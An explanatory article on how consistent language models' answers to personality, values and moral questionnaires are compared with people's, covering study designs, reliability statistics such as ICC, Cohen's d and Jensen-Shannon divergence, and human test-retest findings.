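# How consistent language models' values are compared with people's, and what the comparison shows

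## What is compared and why people serve as the baseline

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that continues text and is trained on a large body of human writing. Since at least 2022, researchers have given these models questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people, covering personality, values and morality. They repeat a question, reword it, or put an unrelated conversation before it, and measure how much the answers change. They want to know whether a model has values (things it treats as important across many choices, such as honesty, security or the welfare of others) or only produces the kind of answers that someone with values would give.

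Some researchers take inconsistency as evidence that models don't have values. Stephen Casper, then a graduate student at MIT, said in MIT News that models do not really have a "stable, coherent set of beliefs and preferences" and are imitators deep down. He was speaking about research such as Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell's *Randomness, Not Representation*, which argues that tests of a model's cultural leanings are unreliable.

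People contradict themselves too, but hardly anyone concludes from this that they have no values. If a man who prizes honesty lies about his age on a dating site, his friends may call him a hypocrite, but they don't doubt that he has values. The gap between values and behavior is familiar enough to psychologists that *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* takes it for granted in its title and examines the reason for it.

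In Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?*, Stanford researcher Jared Moore says models are so inconsistent on controversial topics that "we shouldn't be ascribing these kinds of values to them". But Moore had put the same questions to people. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) reports that the human participants, much like the chat models, were inconsistent on euthanasia and consistent on women's rights. If inconsistency on euthanasia shows that a model has no values on that topic, it should show the same about the participants. If it doesn't show this about people, the argument against the model must rest on something other than inconsistency.

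### How a model takes a questionnaire

A model receives a piece of text, called a prompt, and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The software around it then picks one, either by always taking the most likely option (greedy decoding) or by drawing at random according to the probabilities (sampling). In sampling, a setting called temperature controls how often less likely options are picked. Sampling can therefore produce different answers to the same question even though the model hasn't changed.

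Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, used a broadly typical procedure. Each prompt contained the questionnaire's instructions, one question, the lettered answer options and the word "Answer:". They edited the instructions lightly, for example by replacing "put an X in the box" with an instruction to select an option. They recorded the letter to which the model assigned the highest probability. Each question went into a new prompt that left out the earlier questions and the model's replies. They ran the whole questionnaire 50 times with the options shuffled, because the order of the options can affect the choice, and scored each run as a psychologist would score one person's answers.

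Other studies use different methods. Moore and colleagues used the probabilities models gave to each answer, so a model leaning 60 to 40 towards "yes" counts as different from one leaning 95 to 5, whereas each human participant just gave an answer. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, a test about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. They presented each item separately, ran the test ten times per model, and compared the scores with those of 5,171 adults. Each model's scores barely changed between runs.

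Asking a model each question in a fresh prompt makes the comparison with people uneven, in some ways favoring people and in others the model. A person who fills in a form in one sitting can remember earlier answers, which helps them stay coherent, while a model that sees each question alone cannot. But a person who returns after a month has had experiences that could change their answers, while an unaltered model has not. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns that providers update models silently, and wants researchers to record the version, the date, the temperature and the exact prompts. Without that record, researchers can't tell whether answers differ because the model is inconsistent or because it was changed.

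### Base models and chat models

"The model" can also mean either a base model or a chat model. A base model has gone through only pretraining, in which it learns to predict text, and it will continue any text it is given, whether a sermon or a log file. A chat model is a base model that has been trained further to act as an assistant, a stage called post-training. For Llama 3.1, Meta trained the base model on example responses, had it generate several answers, and kept those scored highest by a second model trained on human preferences. Meta also trained it directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

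Post-training can change what a questionnaire measures. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave their test to the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 70B, the base model scored within the human range on three of the four scales and just under it on the fourth. The chat version rated the world markedly less good, less safe and less alive. This is only one pair of fairly old models, but it shows that a result for a chat model need not hold for its base model. Lopez-Sola and colleagues describe an account in which pretraining gives a model many personas, or characters it can answer as, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, a questionnaire given to a chat model mainly measures the Assistant.

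### The main instruments

*Humanizing LLMs* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveys the many psychological tests that researchers have tried on models. Three families of tests matter most here.

Big Five inventories measure personality. The current Big Five Inventory, the BFI-2, has 60 items. Oliver John and Christopher Soto, who wrote it, label the five traits extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, negative emotionality and open-mindedness in Colby College's *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)*. Every item completes the phrase "I am someone who...", and respondents answer from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The list in EMERGE's *Big Five Inventory-2* opens with "Is outgoing, sociable". Item 16, "Tends to be quiet", describes the opposite tendency, so agreeing strongly with both is inconsistent. Lin cites work by Sühr and colleagues in which models answered in a similarly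 inconsistent way, endorsing both "I am an introvert" and "I am an extrovert".

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire indirectly measures the ten basic values in his theory, which include security, benevolence, power and hedonism. Respondents read short portraits of people and mark on a six-point scale how much each person is like them. An example for hedonism is "It is important to her to have a good time" (Schwartz, 2021, *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*). The portraits are meant to let people recognise their values in someone else even if they have never put them into words.

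Schwartz's ten values form a circle. Neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, are compatible because the same action often serves both. Power and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) sit on opposite sides because pursuing one tends to interfere with the other. The ranking therefore matters more than any single score. GESIS, a German social science institute that documents the 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire used in the European Social Survey, recommends subtracting each respondent's average across all items from their scores before comparing priorities. Otherwise, a person who says "like me" to everything would seem to hold every value strongly.

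The Moral Foundations Questionnaire covers what people consider morally relevant. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) describes the original version as having 30 items on five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In one half, respondents rate how relevant various considerations are to their judgments of right and wrong, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The first consideration on the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* form is "Whether or not someone suffered emotionally". In the other half, respondents agree or disagree with moral statements. Atari and colleagues have since written a successor, the MFQ-2, which splits fairness into equality and proportionality.

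Papers on "the values of language models" draw on all three families, and the differences between them matter. Extraversion, for example, is a trait, a tendency to behave in a certain way. A model could score as consistently extraverted while its ranking of security against benevolence varied widely.

### Three meanings of "consistent"

A claim that a model is consistent needs a second half: consistent across what?

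Consistency may mean that a model gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Psychologists call the match between scores on two occasions test-retest reliability. Consistency may also mean that the answer stays the same after changes that shouldn't matter, such as paraphrasing the question or reordering the options. Or it may mean that the same tendencies appear in different situations, as when someone who is honest with friends is also honest with the tax office. This third kind, called cross-situational consistency, is closest to what people usually mean when they say someone holds a value.

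A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) reports forced choices by eight models. It repeats some scenarios after three to four weeks and separately scores whether a choice stays the same when the story around it changes. A model that scored high on the first measure and low on the second would be predictable for any given prompt but easily swayed by how the story is told. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reports a milder case, in which most models repeated their answers closely within English and within Chinese, but their profiles shifted between the two languages. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (2024) suggests that a model that is certain of its answer each time, but changes that answer with the form of the question, may be responding mostly to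 some part of the prompt other than its meaning.

People can disagree about which changes to a question shouldn't affect the answer. Moore and colleagues compare answers to whether euthanasia is morally acceptable with answers to whether it should be legal. A "yes" to one usually goes with a "yes" to the other, but they note that a person might oppose euthanasia morally and not legally, so they expect less agreement between these answers than between answers to paraphrases. Imperfect translations also make comparisons across languages harder to interpret.

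A person with consistent values need not have the same priorities in every situation. Schwartz treats basic values as "trans-situational" and therefore leaves settings out of the questionnaires, but notes that a person's priorities in a particular setting may vary around their general ones. For example, someone can put achievement first at work and benevolence first at home without being confused about what they value.

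### Steady scores and meaningful scores

Reliability is how consistent a measurement is. Lin lists the forms that matter for models: agreement between repeated runs of the test, agreement between equivalent versions of the prompt, and internal consistency, which is agreement among items that are supposed to measure the same thing. Validity is whether the test measures what its users say it measures. A model that picked option C every time would have perfect test-retest reliability, but its scores would not be a valid measure of anything.

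In *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026), models sorted value statements ten times. Two Qwen3 models produced the same sort on every run, a correlation of 1.000 between repeats, while the correlation for GPT-5.1 was only 0.473. Repeatability did not track resemblance to people, since highly repeatable sorts could lack any recognisably human arrangement of values and less repeatable ones could show some of it. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), models tended to give similar answers to questionnaire items about the same value, but the pattern vanished when the researchers built profiles from the probabilities that the models gave to generated text. The consistent questionnaire answers may reflect recognition of a famous test.

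### Why people are the yardstick

Early studies disagreed about how consistent models are. In 2023, Kovač and colleagues, working mainly with a version of GPT-3.5, found that unrelated text before a question often changed the model's answers more than eight years of early adulthood change people's. They concluded that one should not think of a model as an individual. A year later, Moore and colleagues tested models including Llama 3 and GPT-4o and found that large models were about as consistent as 165 human participants, or more so. All these models are now several generations old. The findings also conflict less than the conclusions do, because Kovač and colleagues changed the context of a question, while Moore and colleagues changed its wording. Their human baselines differed too. Kovač and colleagues used figures from published studies of value change, while Moore and colleagues recruited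 participants to answer the same questions as the models.

Both groups nonetheless used a human baseline, the consistency measured in people on the same or a similar test. People would not meet a standard of perfect consistency. On Moore and colleagues' scale, 0 means no inconsistency and about 0.46 means flipping completely between "support" and "oppose". Their participants averaged 0.29 across related questions on a topic. People's answers to values questionnaires are also imperfectly consistent. Schwartz reports an average internal consistency of 0.57 for the 21-item questionnaire and 0.64 for the 40-item one, where 1 would mean that the items for a value agree perfectly. Atari and colleagues note that the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire falls short of the conventional threshold of 0.70, especially in more diverse samples.

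Those low figures are partly due to the test itself, as well as to inconsistency in people. The 21-item form has only two items for most values, and short scales score low on this measure almost regardless of who answers them. A model can therefore match the human baseline on a poor test without being very consistent.

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) applies both standards. For alternate forms of tests of sexism, racism and morality, the researchers asked only whether a model's consistency fell within the normal human range. Most models' did, though two small Gemma 3 models fell below it on the racism test. For prompt changes that left the meaning intact, the researchers expected a consistency close to 1. Many models fell short of this stricter standard, though most averaged 0.75 or higher. Experiments on people would be needed to learn whether they would reach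 1 under similar changes.

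## How consistency is turned into a number

To compare a model's consistency with people's, researchers have to choose a measure. Psychologists devised most of these measures for groups of people, and applying them to one model run many times can give odd results. The same model answers may look more consistent than a person's on one measure and much less consistent on another.

### Counting unchanged answers

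The simplest measure is the share of answers that stay the same:

share unchanged = questions answered identically both times ÷ all questions

One measure of consistency is the share of answers that stay the same when the questions are repeated. A model that answers 40 questions twice and changes 6 of its answers scores 0.85. Unlike most of the other measures, this one works for a single respondent. But it treats all changes alike, so on a scale from 1 to 6, a change from 5 to 6 lowers the score as much as a change from 1 to 6.

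The score also depends on how often answers would match by chance. Someone who answers yes/no questions by flipping a coin will repeat half of their earlier answers on average, and someone who rolls a die to answer on a six-point scale will repeat a sixth. Chance agreement is higher when one answer is more common than the others. A respondent who says "yes" at random 90% of the time will give matching answers 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A score of 82% may therefore reflect only chance on a yes/no test, though it is usually impressive on a six-point scale.

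### Correlation and the ICC

Psychologists more often add up the items into a score for each trait or value. They then usually calculate test-retest reliability as a correlation, across a group of respondents, between the first scores and the second:

r = covariance of first and second scores ÷ (SD of first scores × SD of second scores)

SD is the standard deviation, roughly how far a typical score lies from the average. Covariance is high when the people who scored above average the first time do so again the second time. The correlation, r, is 1 if the second scores rise in a straight line with the first. A change that everyone shares doesn't affect r, so it is still 1 if every respondent scores half a point higher the second time.

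The intraclass correlation (ICC) can pick up such a shift. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, give it as:

ICC = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + error variance + variance between sessions)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation. The session term covers shifts that the whole group shares, and the error term covers individual changes with no common pattern. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 and everyone gains half a point, this ICC drops to about 0.84 while r stays at 1. Some versions of the ICC omit the session term. *Intraclass correlation* warns against using the simplest of these when scores have shifted systematically, because the result estimates neither of the quantities it might be mistaken for.

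The variance between people appears in both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so an ICC can be low either because individuals are erratic or because they are all much the same. Hedge and colleagues studied laboratory tasks such as the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The interference from the word is so dependable that one large replication project reproduced it in every attempt. Such effects are "reliable" in this sense partly because people differ little in how strongly the task affects them, but this similarity also makes the task a less "reliable" measure of individuals, because it is poor at telling them apart.

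Models make the problem worse, because several chat models may give nearly the same scores. Suppose a group of people has a between-person SD of 0.8 on some value, and each person's score wobbles with an SD of 0.4 from one occasion to the next. If there is no shared shift, then:

people: 0.8² ÷ (0.8² + 0.4²) = 0.64 ÷ 0.80 = 0.80

Now take a set of near-identical models, with an SD of 0.1 between them and a wobble of 0.1 in each:

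models: 0.1² ÷ (0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.01 ÷ 0.02 = 0.50

Each model is four times steadier than a person, but the models get a lower reliability score. By cut-offs that researchers commonly use, the people's reliability is "good" and the models' is "moderate". For the models to reach 0.80, their wobble would have to fall to 0.05, which would make each model eight times steadier than a person.

An easier way to raise the ICC is to add models that give very different answers. If the SD between models were 0.8 and the SD within each model stayed at 0.1, the ICC would be 0.98. *Variability of multidimensional diffusion–relaxation MRI estimates in the human brain* notes that researchers can likewise improve an ICC by selecting human participants with larger differences in age. An ICC for "language models" therefore depends heavily on which models the researchers included.

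With a single model, it isn't clear whose lasting differences the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) would capture. Lin notes that an ICC calculated over repeated runs reflects randomness in how a model responds to a prompt, whereas in human research it reflects real differences within a population. An ICC of 0.80 may therefore not mean the same thing in both kinds of study.

### Rank-order and ipsative correlations

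Two other correlations use only the order of the scores. Rank-order stability measures how well respondents keep their order on one value, for example whether Jack always values tradition more than Jane does. Ipsative stability measures how well values keep their order within one respondent, for example whether Jack always values tradition more than benevolence. Both examples come from *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024).

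If there are no ties, both can use the same formula:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of people or values in the ranking, and d is how many places each one has moved. With Schwartz's ten values, swapping only two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.99, while swapping only the top and bottom values lowers it to 0.02. Some researchers instead put the scores themselves into the formula for r, which gives more weight to large gaps between values.

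An ipsative correlation leaves out the general level of the answers, so it needs no correction for respondents who say "like me" to everything. But when a respondent's scores are close together, their order is unstable. Tiny changes can reorder the values of a respondent who scores them all between 4.4 and 4.6, while one with strong likes and dislikes can change its scores much more and keep the same order. As with the ICC, respondents can score badly either because their answers changed a lot or because their scores differed little to begin with.

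Rank-order stability can only be measured across a group of respondents, so in 2024 Kovač and colleagues had each model play a cast of either 60 characters from J. R. R. Tolkien's books or 50 real people. They ranked the cast on each value after conversations on different topics, correlated the rankings for each pair of topics, and averaged the results. With one model, Mixtral, rank-order stability fell as the conversations grew longer, but ipsative stability did not. Mixtral was getting worse at keeping the characters distinct. As their priorities became more alike, their order on any one value became unstable, although each character's own priorities differed no more between topics than before.

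In their 2023 study, Kovač and colleagues had no characters to rank in the main comparison, so they used 50 shufflings of the answer options as stand-ins for participants. They calculated how well the ranking of the shufflings was preserved from one conversation to another. Strangely, a model would score well on this if its answers depended heavily on option order in the same way every time, whereas a model unaffected by option order would have no ranking to preserve. They averaged this score with a second one, which measured how well the ranking of the conversations was preserved from one shuffling to another. A high second score can mean that each conversation reliably pushes the model's answers in a particular direction, which is close to the opposite of being consistent across conversations.

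### Cohen's d

Cohen's d expresses how far an average has moved in units of spread:

d = (second mean − first mean) ÷ pooled SD

The pooled standard deviation combines the spreads on the two occasions. Dividing a shift by it lets researchers compare shifts on scales of different lengths, as long as the spreads are of the same kind.

In the 2023 study by Kovač and colleagues, the spread for a model was the variation between its 50 runs with shuffled options, whereas in studies of people it is the variation between participants. They concede that the analogy between shufflings and participants isn't perfect, but defend it by saying that researchers use both to make results more robust. That may be a good reason to run a questionnaire 50 times, but it doesn't make the two spreads comparable.

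Suppose the average score for benevolence rises by 0.3 points in a group of people and also in a model. If the people's scores have an SD of 0.6, then d = 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5, which researchers conventionally call a medium effect. If the model's repeated runs have an SD of 0.05, then d = 0.3 ÷ 0.05 = 6. The model's d is twelve times larger, even though both averages rose by the same amount. For the same shift, a model whose scores vary less between runs gets a larger d, which makes it look less consistent between contexts. If its scores were identical on every run within each context, the SD would be zero and any shift would give an infinite d.

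Kovač and colleagues report values of d as large as 5.86 for GPT-3.5 when the context changed, against a maximum of 0.53 in the studies of people. Because d is the shift divided by the spread, a reader can't tell from d alone how large the shift was. A d of 5.86 would be a shift of 0.3 points if the model's runs had a spread of 0.05, but 3.5 points if they had a spread of 0.6, on a scale whose ends are 5 points apart. Lin warns in general that effect sizes for models can be artificially large because models often vary less than people.

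The top of the fraction, the average change, also isn't comparable between people and models. If half of a group gains a full point in benevolence and the other half loses one, everyone has changed but d is 0. Changes in different people partly cancel out in this way, so a study of people can find a small d even when individuals have changed a lot. A model's runs all come from the same respondent, so no other respondent's change can offset its shift.

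Neither objection is enough to dismiss the result, because the same study also reports ipsative correlations. The d of 5.86 was for the value "power", when the questions were given as C++ code instead of as chat. The model's priorities in those two formats had a correlation of only 0.05. The lowest average among the groups of people was 0.59, over spans of four and eight years. Ipsative correlations don't divide by the spread between runs, so a small spread can't have inflated the difference. The model's priorities did change more than people's usually do, but we can't tell from d how much more.

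The choice of measure can also decide which model comes out as the most consistent. Kovač and colleagues compared six models, all from 2023 or earlier, across five text formats. Four of them are enough to show the disagreement:

| Model | Average size of d (lower is steadier) | Rank-order correlation (higher is steadier) | Ipsative correlation (higher is steadier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
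| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Upstage's Llama 65B | 0.97 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Zephyr 7B | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

Of the six models, OpenAssistant came first on d, GPT-3.5 on rank-order stability, and the Upstage model on ipsative stability. Zephyr came second on d but last on both stability correlations. Kovač and colleagues left out models they considered too weak for the task, such as those that gave the same response to every question.

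### Divergence between answer distributions

All the measures so far start from definite answers. Because Moore and colleagues worked with models' answer probabilities, they needed a measure of how far apart several sets of probabilities are. They chose a variant of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two sets of probabilities P and Q, with M halfway between them, the standard divergence is:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

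KL(P, M) = sum over the options of p × log(p ÷ m)

The small p and m are the probabilities that P and M give to an option. KL is 0 if the two sets are identical and grows as they differ. To score more than two answers at once, Moore and colleagues find the centroid, the set of probabilities that has the smallest average divergence from all the answers. The inconsistency score is then:

score = average of JS(centroid, each answer)

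Using probabilities helps researchers distinguish a model that splits its probability about evenly between "yes" and "no" every time from one that gives nearly all of it to "yes" at first and then to "no". If researchers record only each model's top answer, the two can look the same. Moore and colleagues wanted to tell them apart, so they preferred the divergence to entropy, a simpler measure of how mixed a list of answers is.

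Moore and colleagues give a maximum score of about 0.46 for two options and 0.56 for three, but these figures don't follow from the formula as printed. For a complete flip between two options, the formula gives 0.22 with natural logarithms or 0.31 with base-2 logarithms. The square root of the natural-logarithm version matches both published maximums, so the published scores are very probably square roots, although the paper doesn't mention taking one. Taking the square root doesn't change which of two answers lies further from the centroid, but anyone trying to reproduce the scores would need to know about it.

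On that scale, a model scores about 0.035 if it gives "yes" a probability of 55% the first time and 45% the second, which changes its top answer from "yes" to "no". A person who says "yes" and then "no" scores the maximum of about 0.46, because Moore and colleagues recorded people's answers as all or nothing. The person may have been just as undecided as the model. If the researchers had recorded only the model's top answers, it would also have scored about 0.46 instead of 0.035.

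The divergence can also rank models in the opposite order from the first measure in this section. A model that goes from 95% "yes" to 55% "yes" keeps its top answer but scores about 0.18, five times the score of the model that changed its answer. A model that gives exactly 50% to every option on every question scores 0, which means perfect consistency, even though it doesn't lean towards any answer.

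The difference in units could explain much of any gap between people and models. If people lean 70 to 30 towards "yes" on two related questions, and each reply is a random draw in that proportion, a person's two replies will differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). These people would average about 0.2, while a model with the same lean on both questions would score 0. The real participants averaged 0.29, compared with 0.19 for Llama 3.

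Moore and colleagues say in an appendix that they probably overestimated human inconsistency, and they report that the gap between people and models narrows when they score both by entropy. Even that comparison may favour the models, because it uses a model's most probable answer. A model that leans 70 to 30 towards "yes" therefore gives "yes" every time, while a person with the same lean will sometimes say "no". The study wasn't designed to measure how closely people's replies resemble random draws.

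### Comparing like with like

A fair comparison would give people and models the same items and change the same thing between tests. In 2024, Kovač and colleagues compared how much models' values changed between conversation topics with how much young people's values changed over two or eight years. They point out that this favours the models, since years of growing up should change someone more than a conversation about chess. They conclude that a model scoring below people is less stable than people, but a model that matches them hasn't shown human-level stability. This reasoning works fairly well for ipsative correlations. For rank order, it also requires the characters a model plays to differ from one another about as much as the people do. If the model plays them all alike, the correlation will be low even if no character's values have changed much.

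Models and people should also be scored the same way. Researchers could draw one answer per question at random from a model's probabilities, treat it like a participant's answer, and average the results over many draws. Or they could ask people to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, then calculate a divergence for both people and models. People's stated confidence may not match how often they would give that answer, so the first method requires fewer assumptions.

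Researchers who want to use Cohen's d can divide both the model's shift and the group's shift by the SD between people, so that a shift of 0.3 points gives a d of 0.5 for either. They should also treat fifty runs of one model as fifty measurements of a single respondent. Lin cites work showing that analyses that ignore this kind of dependence can understate the uncertainty by a factor of three or more.

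Studies that use questionnaires with numerical scales could avoid much of this problem by also reporting the typical change per respondent in scale points. In the ICC example, they would report typical changes of 0.4 points for people and 0.1 for models alongside the ICCs of 0.80 and 0.50. Readers could then see that the models are steadier and that the questionnaire distinguishes models from one another less well than it does people.

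## How stable people's traits, values and moral judgments are over time

When people fill in the same questionnaire twice, some of their answers differ. They may have changed in between, as a new parent may care more about security than before. They may also have answered inaccurately on one of the occasions because they misread an item, were in a bad mood, or wavered between two options. Psychologists call this measurement error. People who remember their earlier answers may repeat them without rethinking the questions, which can hide both change and error.

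A short interval between tests gives people little time to change but makes their earlier answers easier to remember. Henry, Thielmann and colleagues (2022), in *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100*, recommend about two weeks, and they cite two findings which suggest that memory isn't a big problem by then. Big Five scores were about as reliable after two weeks as after two months, and the typical correlation between people's two answers to a single personality item fell only from 0.70 after a day to 0.63 after four weeks. If people were mostly repeating answers they remembered, reliability would probably fall faster as they forgot.

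### Personality traits

*A meta-analysis of dependability coefficients* (Timo Gnambs, 2014) combined 682 retest correlations for Big Five scores from 14,923 people, who took the second test within two months of the first. The median correlation was 0.816. An older review by Viswesvaran and Ones, *Measurement error in big five factors personality assessment*, found lower averages, from 0.69 for agreeableness to 0.76 for extraversion.

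These figures are for trait scores, which combine the answers to several items. Single answers are much less stable. Henry and colleagues gave 416 people the same 100-item questionnaire twice, about 13 days apart. It measures the six traits of the HEXACO model, an alternative to the Big Five that adds honesty-humility. The median correlation between the two sittings was 0.65 for single items, 0.81 for narrow traits with four items each, and 0.88 for the six main traits, which have 16 items each. The least stable item had a correlation of 0.39.

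Scores are steadier than single answers because accidental errors partly cancel out. If all the items measured exactly the same thing and their errors were unrelated, the reliability of an average of k items would follow from r, the reliability of one:

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r at 0.65, this gives 0.88 for four items and 0.97 for sixteen. The real figures are lower, partly because the items ask about somewhat different things and partly because a bad mood can push many answers in the same direction. Still, comparing a model's single answers with the 0.88 for people's trait scores holds the model to a standard that people's single answers don't meet either.

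Over longer periods, real change explains more of the difference between people's earlier and later answers. Henry and colleagues cite a study in which 214 people took the same questionnaire two years apart. The correlations were 0.80 for honesty-humility, 0.75 for agreeableness and 0.74 for conscientiousness, compared with 0.89, 0.86 and 0.88 over 13 days. About half of the two-year shortfall from a perfect correlation was thus present after two weeks, when few people's personalities would have changed. Dividing each two-year figure by its two-week figure roughly removes the measurement error and gives 0.90, 0.87 and 0.84.

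People's traits also become more stable with age. In a 2000 meta-analysis, Roberts and DelVecchio estimated the rank-order stability of traits over about seven years at 0.54 for people of college age and about 0.74 for people over 50. A human baseline from students is therefore easier for a model to match than one from people over 50.

### Values

The best-known long-term figures for the stability of Schwartz's values come from *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, in which Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues gave 270 people the Portrait Values Questionnaire three times, at four-year intervals, between the ages of 20 and 28. Rank-order stability averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. Over the full eight years it was 0.66, according to Kovač and colleagues, who used that figure as a human baseline in 2024.

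Three rounds of answers make it possible to estimate how much of the instability was error, using a method that the sociologist David Heise published in 1969. Lasting changes add up over time, while errors don't. If all of the instability had come from lasting changes, the eight-year correlation should have been about 0.69 × 0.77 = 0.53. It was higher, so some of the instability in each period must have been error:

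reliability = 0.69 × 0.77 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 0.805

eight-year stability without the error = 0.66 ÷ 0.805 ≈ 0.82

This estimate is rough because it uses averages across ten values and assumes that the questionnaire was equally accurate each time and that people did not tend to drift back to their earlier values. But it suggests that the values of people in their twenties are a good deal more stable than the raw 0.66 implies.

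The other group Kovač and colleagues used was younger. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adolescence*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues followed 382 pupils for two years from the age of ten. Rank-order stability was 0.57, lower than for the young adults over eight years, but ipsative stability was higher, at 0.66 compared with 0.59.

Human ipsative correlations, which compare a person's first and second rankings of their values, can overstate how stable that person's priorities are. Most people rank benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, so even two strangers' rankings will usually correlate. Someone could therefore get a respectable ipsative score while losing most of what was distinctive about their priorities. People also vary widely around the average. Among the young adults, the correlation was above 0.45 for three quarters of them, while the remaining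 quarter had either changed their priorities quite drastically or answered carelessly.

Some of the change in people's values is more than random error. *The Structure of Value Change* reports four longitudinal studies in which compatible values tended to rise or fall together and conflicting ones moved in opposite directions. Someone who came to care more about power, for instance, would tend to care more about achievement and less about universalism. Unrelated errors on individual survey items wouldn't produce this pattern, but a passing mood might, so the pattern alone doesn't show that the changes lasted.

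Even dramatic experiences don't necessarily change a group much. In *Values and Attitudes across Peace Operations*, a thesis on Swedish soldiers who served in Afghanistan, Ralph Sundberg predicted that the soldiers' values and attitudes to violence would mostly stay stable across the deployment. In a contingent of about 320, attitudes to violence in war and to violent punishment were no different afterwards. That result covers attitudes rather than values, and some soldiers may have changed in ways that cancelled out across the group.

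### Moral judgments

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people about the same six dilemmas twice, 6 to 8 days apart. In each dilemma, someone could save several people by causing the death of one, for example by pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway railroad car. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". The researchers changed the characters' names for the second round to make participants less likely to remember the first.

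About half of the ratings (49%) changed, by nearly two points on average. In 14% of cases, participants crossed the middle of the scale, switching between "should" and "should not". Just over half of participants did this on at least one of the six dilemmas. The correlation between the first and second ratings averaged 0.66.

The correlation alone isn't enough to judge stability, as the dilemma about a surgeon who could kill one patient to save five others shows. Its correlation of 0.61 was the second lowest of the six, but it had by far the fewest changes, with only 30% of ratings moving and 8% reversing. The correlation is probably low because people differed little from one another, as with the Stroop task.

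Helzer and colleagues had also reported a correlation of 0.66 in 2017, for people who answered yes or no to the same five dilemmas twice, at least eight days apart. They correlated each person's average across all five dilemmas, while the later figure is an average of the correlations for single dilemmas, so the two results are less comparable than Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest when they treat them as a match. Averages are usually steadier than single answers, so the later participants may have been more consistent. The similar figures could also be due to the later study's use of a seven-point scale instead of yes/no questions.

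In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren compared moral dilemmas with items from two moral questionnaires and found similar stability on three measures, so the instability doesn't seem to be specific to dilemmas. One of the questionnaires was the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, for which published retest figures vary a lot. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite one study that reports 0.68 for its fairness scale and another that reports 0.46. A researcher could make the same model look more or less consistent than people just by choosing between these two studies.

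To test whether people change their answers because they have thought about the question, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited the participants back for a third round, and 241 gave usable answers. Only 16% said they had changed their mind about any dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it. These people accounted for about a sixth of the changed ratings. Participants who scored high on open-mindedness or reflective thinking were hardly more likely to change their answers than others.

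People who had changed a rating between the first two rounds were also more likely to change it again. The researchers take this as a sign that the changes mostly didn't last. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the same pattern would appear if some people were less decided than others, and it doesn't show how many went back to their original answer. Together, the results still suggest that most of the changes didn't come from reasoning.

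In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people to choose which of two patients should get a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the cases appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and of their details shuffled. Participants departed from their own usual choice about 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the case, and did so more often when the reasons for choosing each patient were closely balanced.

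How often a person departs from their usual choice is not directly comparable with how often their answers change between two tests. Someone who picks patient A 80% of the time departs from their usual choice 20% of the time, but two of their answers chosen at random will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each participant's choices in each session, to estimate how much weight they gave to facts such as the years of life a transplant would add, dependent children or past violent crimes. The more days separated two sessions, the more their models differed. Pure noise would make the models differ as much after one day as after ten, so some participants must have changed how they decided over time. They may not have reconsidered their values, though. Some came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, perhaps because they had settled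 on what mattered or because they wanted to get through 60 questions faster.

### Political opinions

Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether unstable answers mean people have no real opinions. In a 1964 essay, Philip Converse examined the answers of Americans who had taken the same survey in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On many policy questions, the correlations between people's answers in different years were low, and about as low over two years as over four. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their answers should have changed more over four years than over two. Converse's clearest case was a question about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. He concluded that a small group held firm opinions on it, while the rest had none and answered more or less at random.

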